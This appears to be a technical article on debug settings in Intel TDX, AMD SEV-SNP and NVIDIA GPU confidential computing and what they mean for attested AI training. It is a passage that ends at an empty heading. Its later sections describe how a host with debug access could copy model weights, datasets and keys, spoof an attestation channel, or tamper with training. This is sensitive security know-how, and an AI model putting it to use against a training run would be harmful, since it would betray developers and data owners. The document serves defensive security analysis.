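# Debug Modes in Confidential Computing and Attested AI Training

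## Confidential virtual machines, attestation and what attested training claims

Confidential computing is a way to run software on someone else's computer without letting the computer's owner read it or tamper with it. Encryption has long protected data on disks and networks, but a processor works on plaintext, and on an ordinary server whoever controls the machine can read that plaintext from memory. Recent server processors prevent this by encrypting the memory of a whole virtual machine with a key that the rest of the computer never gets. They also sign a statement of what the virtual machine contains, which a customer can check remotely. Intel's version is called Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), AMD's is called SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA has extended the idea to the GPUs that train AI models.

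All three vendors also ship a debug or developer setting that removes some protection so that engineers can look for faults, and the signed statement shows whether it is on. For most software, this setting is a detail of the development process. Training a large model is a harder case because the job runs for weeks or months, often on rented machines, and breaks down regularly, and because the developer may have to support claims to outsiders about how the model was made.

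### What the host can do

A program called the hypervisor divides a physical server among virtual machines (VMs) belonging to different tenants. The hypervisor, the server's operating system and the people who run both make up the host. On an ordinary server, the host can read or change any page of a tenant's memory, or stop the VM and copy its registers. In a training job, that memory holds the training data, the model's weights and the code. A dishonest administrator could copy the weights. An intruder who has taken over the hypervisor could alter the weights or swap a batch of data, and the tenant would probably never know.

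A confidential VM is a VM whose memory and registers the processor protects from the host. In effect, the tenant trusts the chipmaker instead of the cloud company. Intel's white paper on TDX lists the trusted components as the processor, a small Intel-signed program called the TDX module, the code that loads that module, and a component that signs statements. It excludes the host operating system, the hypervisor, the BIOS, attached devices and the platform's administrators.

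The white paper also lists attacks that TDX does not prevent. The host still allocates processor time and memory, so it can deprive a VM of either or stop it at any time. An attacker with physical access to the memory could record old contents and replay them later. Research designs that build on these processors usually don't address side channels either, which are leaks through timing, power draw and similar signals.

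### Inside the protected area

When the host asks for a new confidential VM, the TDX module gives the VM its own memory key, which the processor generates and no software can read. The processor stores a 28-bit authentication code with each line of memory, and the code also covers a bit marking the line as private to a confidential VM. A host that reads such a line gets a fixed pattern. If the host corrupts the line, the authentication check fails at the VM's next read and the VM terminates. Before control returns to the host, the TDX module saves the VM's registers to protected memory and then wipes them. AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) describes a comparable arrangement, in which firmware on a dedicated security processor manages the keys and a system-wide table stops the hypervisor from mapping one physical page into two VMs.

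A confidential VM needs disks and a network, so it cannot keep all its memory private and marks some pages as shared with the host. The Linux kernel documentation's *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* page states that the host fully controls the contents of shared pages and that they must never hold anything sensitive. Software in the VM has to encrypt model weights, log files, crash dumps and any other secrets before writing them to shared pages.

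A GPU starts outside this boundary. The host assigns it to the VM, and NVIDIA's driver, running inside the VM, then performs a handshake with the GPU to agree on session keys. The GPU also produces a signed report on its own firmware and settings. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of NVIDIA's H100, traces the signing key to identities embedded in the silicon. According to the study, data crosses between the two chips through an unprotected staging buffer, where the VM leaves it signed or encrypted with the session keys.

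The newer Blackwell GPUs also encrypt traffic between GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown from confidential computing on a server with eight of them. Training slowed by 10 to 13 percent, entirely because of the encrypted traffic between GPUs, while well-configured inference slowed by only about 1 to 3 percent. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor, and they assumed the setup was secure.

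A single confidential VM still covers only a small part of a large training run. For the older Hopper generation, NVIDIA offers a mode that puts eight GPUs and four switches into one confidential VM but does not encrypt the links between them. NVIDIA gives the same eight-GPU limit for Blackwell, and according to its *Confidential AI Solutions* page, the protection extends to a full rack in the Vera Rubin generation. A run on tens of thousands of GPUs would therefore use hundreds or thousands of confidential VMs, each with its own attestation report.

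### Attestation, step by step

The host builds the VM, so it could instead build a different one, or one with no protection, and give the tenant that address. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* that trust in the VM can come only from remote attestation. An attestation report is a hardware-signed statement of what went into a confidential VM or a GPU and how it is configured. A verifier is whoever checks such reports against a policy before trusting the machine.

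Launch measurement comes first. As the host loads the VM's initial memory, Intel's TDX module hashes the pages and details such as their addresses into the MRTD register. On AMD machines, the firmware computes a similar hash across three commands that open, fill and close the launch, and the last command fixes the hash. The host can load any initial contents, but it cannot make the hash match contents it did not load.

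The report also contains configuration fields for settings that the hash leaves out, such as whether the host may debug the VM. Intel includes these attributes in the report but does not hash them into the launch measurement, so a debuggable VM and a locked one can have identical hashes, and a verifier has to read the attributes separately. AMD uses an eight-byte guest policy, which the firmware binds to the VM at launch and which can't be changed afterwards. The policy contains the debug bit and other settings, such as the minimum firmware version. The tenant can also supply a signed block containing the hash and policy it expects, and the firmware compares both with the real values before the VM runs.

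Software inside the VM requests a report and supplies 64 bytes of its choice to include in it. On Intel machines, the TDX module returns a report that only the same machine can check. A separate Intel component, the quoting enclave, checks it there and converts it into a signed quote that anyone can verify. AMD's security processor signs the report directly, normally with a key that depends on the individual chip and its firmware version. If the verifier sends a random number and finds it in the 64 bytes, the report is fresh. If the VM puts its public key there, the verifier knows that a channel encrypted to that key ends inside this particular VM.

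The verifier then applies its policy by checking the signature back to Intel or AMD, comparing the launch measurement with the value for the software it has approved, reading the configuration fields, and requiring recent enough firmware. For a training job, it does the same with the GPU's report. A debuggable VM's report also has a valid signature, so checking the signature alone shows only that the report is genuine.

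Key release enforces the attestation check. The data and weights arrive encrypted, and a key server releases the decryption keys only to a machine whose report passes the policy. The Linux kernel documentation gives the example of a server that releases the key to a VM's encrypted disk. In training, the keys might decrypt a licensed dataset or the last saved copy of the weights. A verifier that later discovers a problem can refuse further keys but cannot take back those already released.

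### Launch measurement and runtime measurement

The launch measurement is final before the VM executes its first instruction. On Intel machines it covers the firmware and initial configuration, while the kernel, its command-line options and the programs that do the training load later. Runtime measurement is meant for these. TDX gives each VM a few extra registers that software inside the VM can extend but cannot overwrite. Extending means hashing the old value together with the new entry:

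new value = hash(old value ‖ hash of the new item)

Nobody can remove an entry once it is added, and the only practical way to reach a given final value is to repeat the same entries in the same order. *SoK* (2025), a study of confidential VMs in public clouds, describes the same rule in the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), an older security chip. AMD's reports have no such registers of their own, so operators who want runtime measurement there can use a virtual TPM, a software copy of the chip. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) notes that a compromised host can undermine a virtual TPM that depends on the hypervisor, so recent designs run it inside the confidential VM.

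Runtime measurement depends on some program to do the measuring. If the startup code hashes the training script before running it, the register reflects the script. If an engineer logs in a week later and runs a tool that nothing hashes, the register doesn't change. *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)* (2026) adds that cloud customers often get evidence about the platform and the launch, but little or no visibility into the code that runs. Chantasantitam and colleagues try to go further by routing a program's memory writes and indirect function calls through a monitor, which marks the output as suspect if anything but the requested operation touched it. In tests far smaller than a training run on thousands of GPUs, the prototype made inference take 1.07 times as long for a decision tree and 2.13 times as long for a small neural network.

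### Two claims, and who relies on them

Attested training is training on machines whose attestation reports support two claims about the run. The secrecy claim is that the host did not see the data or the weights, and the integrity claim is that the model came from specific code and data. A debugging tool that only reads memory can break secrecy without changing the computation, while one that writes memory can break integrity by changing the model.

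The developer, who owns the code and the weights, relies on secrecy against the cloud operator, and on integrity to the extent that it fears the host might sabotage the run. A data owner, such as a hospital or a publisher, relies mainly on secrecy, sometimes against the developer as well. A confidential VM alone does not protect the data from the developer, because it hides memory from the host but not from people who can log in to the VM. For that protection, the data owner must also approve the code and release its keys only to machines that run it. An outside verifier, such as a regulator, a customer or an auditor, relies on integrity, usually against the developer. The cloud operator needs neither claim for its own safety, but it benefits from being able to show customers that it could not have seen their data.

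Integrity can also be checked after training by recomputation, but secrecy cannot, because replaying the training does not reveal whether someone copied the weights out of memory. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes a system that gets evidence of integrity without confidential hardware. It writes a fingerprint of the weights and data at each training step into a signed chain, then replays a random selection of steps. On a model with 2 billion parameters, training took at most 1.19 times as long. The practical version assumes that the trainer cannot forge or modify an obfuscated program that ships with the system, which is a weaker basis for trust than a key built into the chip. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) assumes that large models will not fit into one machine's protected area, so its method runs fine-tuning on ordinary hardware and recomputes sampled blocks inside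 a protected CPU when a client asks.

### What the evidence contains

One design for language models shows what a verifier would actually receive. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, built it on a TDX server with an H100 GPU. For a training run, software in the confidential VM hashes the training settings, the model architecture, the tokenizer, the dataset and the finished model. It adds the GPU's own attestation token, and binds all of this, along with the name of the operation and the requester's challenge, into the 64-byte field of the VM's report. The signed result ties one model hash to one set of inputs, one software image and one GPU. The dataset needs special treatment, because it can be too big for protected memory and sits on a disk that the host controls, while training reads it in random order. The software therefore hashes each record d as it reads it,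 together with the record's position, and multiplies the results in a finite field:

dataset hash = h(d₁‖1) · h(d₂‖2) · … · h(dₙ‖n)

The product does not depend on the order in which records are read, but replacing or altering a record changes it. This check lengthened a simple statistical pass over a dataset by about 74 percent, from 332 minutes to 577, though the overall overhead for common operations stayed under 11 percent. The training demonstration used the 124-million-parameter GPT-2.

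A real model goes through many such operations, which must be linked. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) links them by putting the hash of each input's signed record into the output's signed record and storing the records in an append-only log. A verifier can then trace a finished model back through fine-tuning to the original data. These linked reports, hashes and logs make up a training record. The Atlas prototype added less than 8 percent to training time in tests mainly of fine-tuning small language models, and its designers left distributed training and fuller GPU attestation for later. Neither team has demonstrated its design on a run spread over many machines.

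### Why training jobs need debugging

Large training jobs fail often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports that a recurring Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs suffered 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day, or roughly nine a day if each server holds eight GPUs. Most came from hardware, and automation often handled them well. Interruptions from invalid or silently corrupted values were harder to diagnose. Engineers traced 37 of them to seven machines, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a stuck job may write no logs until a timeout of 30 or 60 minutes. One slow machine can also hold up the entire run without giving any error code, according to *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an account of pre-training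 on 504 GPUs. Engineers also stop jobs on purpose. ByteDance counted 9,582 restarts in three months to change code or data, and in an attested run a code change means a new hash for the verifier to approve. To find the cause of a fault, an engineer would normally attach a debugger, dump memory or trace what the GPU is doing, but a confidential VM blocks these kinds of access when the requests come from the host.

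## What the Intel and AMD debug settings let the host do

Intel and AMD each offer a setting that gives this access back to the host. Intel's is the DEBUG attribute of a confidential VM, and AMD's is a DEBUG bit in the VM's guest policy. With either setting on, the processor still encrypts the VM's memory with the VM's own key, so a host that reads the memory directly gets nothing useful. But the trusted component that guards the VM, which is the TDX module on Intel machines and the security processor's firmware on AMD machines, decrypts the memory at the host's request. It can also write the host's changes back in encrypted form.

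The host supplies the setting when it creates the VM, and nobody can change it afterwards. An operator therefore can't switch debugging on partway through a training run to copy the weights, and an engineer who needs it to investigate a hanging job would have to start the job again in a new VM.

### Intel's DEBUG attribute

The *TDX Module Base Architecture Specification* (Intel, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of debugging. In-guest debugging uses tools that run inside the VM and works whether DEBUG is on or off. Host-side debugging uses tools that run outside the VM, and the TDX module allows it only when DEBUG is on.

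To create a VM, the host fills in a 1,024-byte structure of parameters and passes it to TDH.MNG.INIT, one of the functions that the TDX module offers to the host. The structure includes ATTRIBUTES, a field of 64 bits, and DEBUG is bit 0. *Intel TDX Module ABI*, an unofficial guide to the interface, sorts the attributes into four groups:

- The "under debug" group contains DEBUG, which makes the VM untrusted when it is on.
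- The "under profiling" group controls whether performance data becomes visible outside the VM, which can create side channels.
- The "security" group contains features that strengthen the VM, such as a defense against a host that interrupts it after every instruction, and features that weaken it, such as permission to migrate.
- The "other" group contains the remaining attributes, which also appear in the attestation report.

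Intel also publishes tables of the control fields that the TDX module keeps for each VM, showing how each party can access them. The host and the software inside the VM can both read the ATTRIBUTES field, but neither can write it, even when DEBUG is on. A host therefore can't start a VM with debugging on, tamper with it, and then clear the DEBUG bit before the VM requests its attestation report. This rule depends on the TDX module's code being correct, and a flaw in the migration code, made public in 2026, showed that the rule can fail.

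The DEBUG attribute marks a single VM as a debug VM. A separate flag shows whether the TDX module, the software that protects every confidential VM on the machine, is a debug build. Intel's table of *global metadata* lists this flag in the module's own attributes, with 0 for a production module and 1 for a debug module.

### What each Intel function reaches

The module's host-side functions are designed to let the host run a VM without seeing inside it. Intel lists what each function can access with DEBUG off and with DEBUG on.

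**TDH.MEM.RD and TDH.MEM.WR** read and write private memory. The host can use them on a VM only when DEBUG is on, and they then reach all of the VM's private memory. Authentication codes would normally expose a change to that memory at the VM's next read, but they don't expose changes made with TDH.MEM.WR. The module writes with the VM's own key, and the memory controller computes a new, valid code, so the VM reads the altered data without any error.

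**TDH.VP.RD and TDH.VP.WR** read and write the state of one virtual processor. With DEBUG off, they can access only fields that Intel does not consider secret. With DEBUG on, they can also access the registers that the module saved when the VM last stopped running, including the extended registers that vector and matrix instructions use. These registers can contain model data or an encryption key that the program was using. Since the host can also write to them, it can change the program's values or make the VM resume from a different instruction.

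**TDH.MNG.RD and TDH.MNG.WR** read and write control data for the whole VM. Intel's summary marks them as not applicable with DEBUG off, but its field tables allow some access. In a production VM, the host can read the launch measurement, the attributes and the number of virtual processors, and can write a few settings, such as a timeout. With DEBUG on, the host can access several more fields. It can read the runtime measurement registers but not write them. It can also write a field that controls whether the module warns the VM about a suspected zero-step attack, in which the host keeps interrupting the VM before an instruction can finish.

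**TDH.MEM.SEPT.RD and TDH.PHYMEM.PAGE.RDMD** work the same way whether DEBUG is on or off. The first reads entries of the secure page table, where the module maps the VM's private memory to physical memory. The second reads the module's records about a physical page. The host can always read this map of the VM's memory, and DEBUG also lets it read the contents.

Even with DEBUG on, the host can't read the VM's memory key or the keys that protect a VM during migration. This doesn't protect the training job much, because the host can request plaintext without having the memory key.

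### Stopping and steering a debug VM

A debugger also has to stop a program at a chosen point. Intel's DEBUG attribute lets the host do this from outside the VM by changing the fields that decide which events interrupt the VM and return control to the host. For example, the host can interrupt the VM at every page fault, which occurs when a program accesses an address that has no valid mapping.

In a production VM, an interruption of that kind should never happen. If one did, the module would treat it as a fatal error, and the VM could not continue. In a debug VM, the module instead hands control to the host, which can read the registers and memory, make changes and resume the VM. Intel warns that a bad change to the saved state can prevent the VM from restarting.

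Processors keep breakpoint addresses in a small set of debug registers, which software inside the VM could overwrite. To protect its breakpoints, the host can set a bit that raises an exception whenever the VM touches these registers, and have that exception sent to the host. It can also turn on branch trace messages, which record the jumps the program makes and which a VM can't turn on for itself. These tools let the host follow the program's path through its code as well as its data.

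Intel describes a debuggable VM as "by nature, untrusted" and forbids migrating it, so its MIGRATABLE attribute must be 0. Other VMs on the same machine keep their protection, which lets a cloud operator run a debug VM beside production ones.

Debug access goes to the host, which in a rented data center means the cloud operator. A developer who rents the machine has no debugger attached to the hypervisor and would have to ask the operator to run one. In a cloud training job, the DEBUG attribute therefore exposes the weights to the operator, whom the developer was trying to keep out, and may not help the developer directly.

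### AMD's guest policy

AMD stores its debug setting in the guest policy, which the host passes to the firmware in SNP_LAUNCH_START, the command that begins a launch. According to AMD, bit 19 is 0 if the policy forbids debugging and 1 if it allows it.

Suppose the owner's policy also allows two threads per processor core and requires at least version 1.51 of the firmware interface. In hexadecimal, the policy is 0x30133 with debugging forbidden and 0xB0133 with debugging allowed. The two values differ in one digit, and the launch measurement is the same for both, as on Intel machines.

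AMD says the VM's owner provides the policy, but the host issues the launch command and could put a different policy into it.

AMD also differs from Intel in that its launch checks do not reject a VM for allowing both debugging and migration. The policy moves with the VM, and the destination machine's firmware enforces it, so migration neither adds nor removes the debug permission.

### AMD's two debug commands

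SNP_DBG_DECRYPT reads a VM's memory. The host gives the firmware three addresses: the page that holds the firmware's records for the VM, the 4 KB region to decrypt, and a destination page. The firmware then makes the following checks:

1. The VM is launching or running, and the firmware has assigned it a slot for its memory key.
2. The VM's policy allows debugging. If it does not, the command stops with the error POLICY_FAILURE.
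3. The source page belongs to this VM and is in one of four states: Guest-Valid, Guest-Invalid, Pre-Guest or Pre-Swap.
4. The destination is a page that the host has handed over to the firmware.

If all the checks pass, the firmware decrypts the region with the VM's key and writes the plaintext to the destination page. The host then takes that page back with another command and reads it. Each decryption covers 4 KB, even when the VM uses 2 MB pages.

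The page's state matters more for writing than for reading. A Guest-Valid page is an ordinary page that the VM has accepted and uses. In the Pre-Guest and Pre-Swap states, the system-wide page table marks the page as immutable so that its owner and address can't change while the firmware works on it. SNP_DBG_DECRYPT accepts a page in any of the four states, including one the VM is using.

SNP_DBG_ENCRYPT takes 4 KB of plaintext from the host, encrypts it with the VM's key and stores it in the VM's memory. It checks the policy in the same way, but the destination must be a Pre-Guest or Pre-Swap page. To write to an ordinary page, the host therefore has to put it into the Pre-Swap state first, then use the command that reclaims pages to make it Guest-Valid again. This takes more work than on Intel machines, but the host can still do it.

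AMD has no separate debug commands for registers because the host can read them from memory. When a virtual processor stops, the hardware saves its registers in an encrypted 4 KB page called the VM save area, which the host can decrypt like any other page. Newer AMD processors can mask some saved registers by combining them with a random number. The firmware stores that number in the save area when it sets up the page, and lists the masked fields in another page of the VM's memory, so a host that can decrypt both pages can undo the masking.

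### The page of communication keys

When an AMD VM launches, the firmware can insert a 4 KB secrets page that contains four 256-bit keys. Software in the VM uses these keys to encrypt its messages to the security processor, including requests for attestation reports. The host carries these messages but normally can't read or forge them, because it doesn't have the keys.

With debugging allowed, the host can read all four keys with a single SNP_DBG_DECRYPT call on the secrets page. It can then write its own request for an attestation report and encrypt it with one of the keys. The report will include 64 bytes that the host chooses, where it could put its own public key. The security processor would sign the report as usual, with the VM's correct launch measurement. A verifier that overlooked the debug bit would open an encrypted channel to the host while believing that the channel ended inside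 the VM.

The VM might notice if the host sends a request in its name. The firmware requires each message to have a sequence number one higher than the last, so the VM's own next request would use an old number and fail. But the host can also write to the VM's memory and correct the count there.

A host with an Intel debug VM can reach the same result by changing the 64 bytes in the VM's memory just before the VM requests its report. On both platforms the signature is genuine, and the evidence of debugging is in the signed attributes or policy.

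### How the identity block fixes the policy

Because the host passes in the policy, AMD provides the identity block, a signed block in which the owner states the launch measurement and policy it expects. The block also contains identifiers for the software image and a version number. The firmware checks the block when the host passes it to SNP_LAUNCH_FINISH, the last command of the launch.

Suppose that the owner signs a block with the policy 0x30133, and that the host wants to run the VM with 0xB0133. The host has four options:

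- It can pass in the owner's block unchanged. The policies differ, the firmware returns POLICY_FAILURE, and the VM never runs.
- It can edit the policy in the block. The owner's signature no longer fits, and the firmware returns BAD_SIGNATURE.
- It can sign a new block with a key of its own. The VM runs, but its attestation report contains the hash of the host's key instead of the owner's.
- It can leave the block out, since AMD makes it optional. The VM runs, and the report contains zeros where the hash of the owner's key would be.

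The first two attempts fail on the machine itself. The last two succeed, and only a verifier that checks the report for the owner's key would detect them. The block therefore fixes the policy for every VM that carries the owner's key, but it can't stop a host from starting the same software without that key.

The firmware compares the block at the end of the launch, but the debug commands already work before then. A host could therefore decrypt the initial memory of a VM that will fail the comparison. It would gain little, because it loaded that memory itself and the keys on the secrets page belong to a VM that will never run.

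Owners with many software images can use a second key, the author key, to sign the key that signs each block. The report then contains hashes of both keys, so a verifier could recognize an owner by the author key even if the owner uses a different block-signing key for each image.

### The opposite bit in older SEV

AMD's earlier versions of this technology, SEV and SEV-ES, also have debug commands. The Linux kernel documentation's *Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV)* page describes one command that decrypts a memory region and another that encrypts one. Both return an error if the policy does not allow debugging. The policy bit works the other way around in these versions, however. Bit 0 means "no debug", so 1 forbids debugging and 0 allows it.

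A policy of all zeros therefore allows debugging on older SEV, while a zero in bit 19 forbids it on SEV-SNP. Setting bit 0 turns debugging on for Intel and forbids it on older SEV, but on SEV-SNP that bit is part of the minimum version number. A tool that reads the same bit on all three systems would misinterpret some settings and could accept a debuggable VM as a locked one.

### How the Linux kernel uses the settings

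Linux treats a debug VM differently both as the guest inside it and as the host. *x86/tdx* (Shutemov, 2023), a change to the Linux kernel, gives an example from inside an Intel VM. It concerns what happens when the VM accesses a private address that has no proper entry in the secure page table. A malicious or faulty hypervisor can cause this, and so can an ordinary bug in the VM's own software, such as a write past the end of a buffer.

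Intel's SEPT_VE_DISABLE attribute determines what happens next. If it is off, the VM receives an exception and its software can respond, and if it is on, the VM can't continue. In production, Linux requires the attribute to be on, because continuing after a possible attack is dangerous, and it stops at startup if the host has left it off. But a VM that can't continue also can't print an error message, so whoever investigates the crash has no record of which function caused it.

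Shutemov therefore relaxed the startup check when DEBUG is on, so Linux prints a warning and continues. If the VM later touches a badly mapped private address, the exception handler deliberately stops the kernel and prints a backtrace, the list of function calls that led to the fault. Developers can use the backtrace for debugging.

Because of this relaxation, debug and production VMs respond differently to the same memory fault, so a crash in one may look unlike a crash in the other. The same developer, whose name is also spelled Shutsemau, made the kernel print its Intel attributes at startup. This message helps engineers tell which kind of VM is running, although the host could alter it in a debug VM.

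*KVM*, a March 2025 patch by Lendacky for the hypervisor built into Linux, uses the AMD setting to let the host read a confidential VM's saved registers. When an AMD VM exits with an invalid state, the hypervisor prints the VM's control data to the host's log, but a confidential VM's saved registers are encrypted and would not be readable there. With the patch, the hypervisor checks the VM's policy, using bit 19 for SEV-SNP and bit 0, whose meaning is reversed, for the older versions. If the policy allows debugging, the hypervisor has the firmware decrypt the save area and prints some of the contents. Sean Christopherson, who was applying the patch, agreed to a change that lets the same routine work while the host is shutting a VM down.

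Such a patch is convenient, but it weakens secrecy because register contents can leave the VM without anyone attaching a debugger. A crash alone can write them to an ordinary log file on the host, and backups and log-collection systems may copy them further.

### The two settings side by side

| | Intel TDX | AMD SEV-SNP |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | DEBUG, bit 0 of ATTRIBUTES | DEBUG, bit 19 of the guest policy |
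| Who sets it | The host | The host; the owner can state the required value in a signed identity block |
| When | At initialization, through TDH.MNG.INIT | At the start of launch, through SNP_LAUNCH_START |
| Can it change later? | No | No |
| What the host can read | All private memory, saved registers and more of the VM's control data | Any 4 KB region of the VM's memory, including saved registers |
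| What the host can write | Private memory, registers and the controls that decide when the VM stops | 4 KB regions in pages that are in the Pre-Guest or Pre-Swap state |
| Migration | Forbidden for a debug VM | A separate policy bit decides |
| Where it appears | The attributes in the attestation report | The policy in the attestation report |

The value in both columns originally comes from the signed report, but some verifiers receive it through an intermediate service. The IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024), a draft format for passing on attestation results, gives Intel's debug bit its own true-or-false field alongside the full set of attributes.

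### What a host could take from a training VM

A debug VM exposes whatever is in its memory when the host reads it. In a training job, most of the live weights are in the GPUs. The contents of the processor's memory change over time and include the current batches of data, the training code, encryption keys, and the weights and optimizer state whenever the job loads or saves a checkpoint.

A worked example gives an idea of the amounts. Assume a model with 70 billion parameters, trained in 16 confidential VMs with eight GPUs each. Assume also that the job stores three 32-bit numbers for each parameter: the weight itself and the two running averages that the widely used Adam optimizer keeps. A full checkpoint is then

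70 billion × 3 × 4 bytes = 840 GB,

and each VM handles one sixteenth of it, or 52.5 GB. At 4 KB (4,096 bytes) per SNP_DBG_DECRYPT call, copying one VM's share takes about 12.8 million calls. If each call took one millisecond, which is an assumption for illustration, the copy would take about three and a half hours.

A host that wants to use the model but not continue the training needs only the weights. At 16 bits each, the weights take up 140 GB, or 8.75 GB per VM. Copying one VM's share would take about 2.1 million calls and, on the same assumption, around 36 minutes. Copying all the memory of a VM with 1 TiB would take 268 million calls and about three days. The size of the memory slows indiscriminate copying, but it doesn't protect a checkpoint that the host can locate.

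The training data would be easier to take than the weights. If each of a VM's eight GPUs processes eight sequences of 8,192 tokens per step, and the job stores each token as a 4-byte number, one step's batch is 2 MiB, which the host could read in 512 calls. A host could read every batch that passes through the VM and collect a licensed dataset during the run.

Keys are smaller still. A typical 256-bit key for a dataset or a checkpoint occupies 32 bytes, so one call can be enough once the host knows where the key is. To find it, the host can follow the VM's own page tables:

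1. It reads the saved registers, which include the address of the top-level page table.
2. It reads one entry at each level of the table. With the usual four levels, this takes four calls.
3. It reads the page that the last entry points to.

On AMD, the host also has to translate each address inside the VM into a physical one, which it can do because it manages that mapping. Knowing which address to look up is harder, but a host with a copy of the software image can work out much of this beforehand.

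With the keys, the host no longer needs to copy checkpoints out of memory. It usually controls the disks that store the encrypted checkpoints and datasets, so it can decrypt them at any time, including files from before the debug VM started if the job used the same key. In the example, each VM holds a sixteenth of the checkpoint, but if all 16 received the same checkpoint key, the host can decrypt the whole checkpoint with the key from one debug VM.

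The GPUs provide little protection against this kind of host, even when their own debugging features are off, because they trust the VM. A host that reads the NVIDIA driver's session keys from the VM's memory can decrypt data as it passes through the shared staging buffer. It could also change the driver or the training program to copy GPU memory into ordinary memory.

If the host steals live data by copying the VM's memory while the VM runs, the copy mixes values from different training steps. The host can pause the VM to get a consistent copy, but the other machines in the job would soon be waiting for it. To the engineers, this would look like one of the hangs common in large jobs, so they might not suspect the host.

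Writing to the guest's memory takes far less work than copying it. To sabotage a model, a host could change a few instructions in the training code, replace some examples in a batch, or alter a checkpoint before the job saves it. The runtime measurement would still match the approved script, because nothing hashes the script again once it is in memory.

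## What NVIDIA's developer tools mode changes

The Intel and AMD debug settings open the processor's memory to the host, but in a training job most of the live weights are in the GPUs. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode is a separate setting that controls how well each GPU protects them. Setting it to CC-DevTools, or developer tools mode, lets engineers measure how fast a program runs on the GPU and where it waits. NVIDIA's descriptions are inconsistent about how much protection this mode leaves in place.

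### What the GPU normally protects

For *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified*, Gu, Stephen and colleagues (2025) studied the H100 by modifying NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver and watching how it communicates with the GPU. In the protected mode, the GPU reserves most of its memory, around 90 percent in their example, for confidential computation. A firewall stops the host from reaching this region over PCIe, the connection between the processor and the GPU. According to the slides *Hopper Confidential Computing* (Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud, 2023), a second firewall blocks other GPUs from reaching it over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Only the GPU's copy engines can move data out of the region, and they encrypt it first.

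Data inside the region is not encrypted. NVIDIA considers the H100's memory, which sits in the same package as the chip, safe against ordinary physical attacks. The weights are therefore in plaintext there, and the firewalls keep the host from reading them. On the processor, by contrast, a host that gets past the access checks still finds encrypted memory.

Gu and colleagues measured how much the PCIe firewall hides. Their program acted as a hostile host and read the GPU's 16 MB window of control registers four bytes at a time, for about 4.2 million reads. On an H100 with protection off, 7.94 percent of the reads returned nonzero values and 80.25 percent returned error codes. With protection on, 99.78 percent returned zero and only 1,042 reads returned anything else of substance. NVIDIA doesn't document those 1,042 registers, so the researchers couldn't tell what they contain and asked the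 company why the host needs them.

### The four modes and who selects them

When confidential computing is off, the GPU works normally and the host can read all of its memory. Turning it on activates the firewalls and encrypted transfers. Developer tools mode is a variant of the on mode for profiling. The fourth option, Protected PCIe, is the eight-GPU mode for the Hopper generation (the H100 and H200).

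The host sets the mode by writing it to a small memory chip on the GPU board, either from its operating system or through the server's management controller, and then resetting the GPU. During the reset, firmware wipes the GPU's memory, registers and all session keys before anyone can use the GPU again. A host can't switch a GPU to developer tools mode in the middle of a training run and read the data on it, because the reset would erase the weights on that GPU and crash the job.

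Server administrators usually do this with scripts. Instructions from Lenovo Press use a script that sets the mode on every GPU in the machine and resets each one. On clusters that use Kubernetes, a system that schedules software across many servers, the administrator changes a label on the server instead. According to NVIDIA's *Managing the Confidential Computing Mode*, the cluster software then changes the mode and resets the GPU, but it doesn't stop users' jobs first, so the administrator has to make sure that none are running. As with the CPU debug settings, a developer who rents the machine has to ask the operator to change the mode.

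The mode also outlasts the VM, because it stays in the memory chip until someone changes it. An Intel or AMD debug setting belongs to one VM and disappears with it. If an engineer profiles a program on Monday and nobody switches the mode back, the GPU will still be in developer tools mode when another VM receives it on Tuesday.

### Which protections the mode removes

NVIDIA consistently says that developer tools mode turns on the GPU's performance counters. In its early descriptions, the driver also uses the same path as in the on mode, with encrypted transfers through the staging buffer, but those descriptions conflict on whether the firewalls remain in effect.

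*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*, an NVIDIA white paper (Nertney, 2023), gives the narrowest description of the mode. It describes the GPU as being in the full "on" mode "except for the data paths required to run the developer tools". According to the white paper, encryption and the staging buffers remain in use, and only access to the counters opens up.

In a blog post from the same early-access period, NVIDIA describes a "partial CC mode" that has the same workflow as the on mode, but "with security protections disabled and performance counters enabled". Rogers and Delignat-Lavaud's slides also list the protections as off in developer tools mode, with the driver using the same paths as before. An answer on NVIDIA's developer forum, in the thread *Is "CC mode = on" available?*, contrasts the "full encryption mode" with developer tools mode, which could mean that developer tools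 mode encrypts less.

If the white paper is right, the host gains little beyond a possible view of the counters, and the weights stay behind the firewall. On the other reading, the driver still encrypts everything it sends, so the program runs at a realistic speed, but the GPU no longer enforces isolation. The host could then ignore the encrypted traffic and read the weights directly from GPU memory. It might also be able to change them, which would threaten the integrity of the run as well as its secrecy.

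NVIDIA's operations guide from late 2025 explains that firewalls block developer tools such as Nsight Systems in the protected mode (NVIDIA, 2025). Some part of the firewalls must therefore open for those tools to work, but it could be only the part in front of the counter registers. The white paper also describes how the on mode disables JTAG, a hardware debugging port, and restricts what the management controller can see, but it doesn't specify whether either restriction still applies in developer tools mode.

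To settle the question about the firewalls, researchers could repeat the register scan on a GPU in developer tools mode, then have the VM write a known pattern into the protected region and try to read it from the host. Gu and colleagues scanned GPUs only with protection off and on, so their measurements don't cover this mode.

Even on the worse reading, the mode differs from a CPU debug setting. Intel and AMD document exactly what each of their debug commands can access, while NVIDIA documents no command for reading or writing GPU memory in developer tools mode. The profiling tools run inside the VM, whose memory stays protected. On the white paper's reading, the mode most resembles Intel's "under profiling" attributes, which can make performance data visible outside a VM. But until NVIDIA publishes a precise list of what the mode exposes, a developer who finds that a job ran on a GPU in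 this mode should probably assume that the host could have read everything on the GPU.

### Why the protected mode turns the counters off

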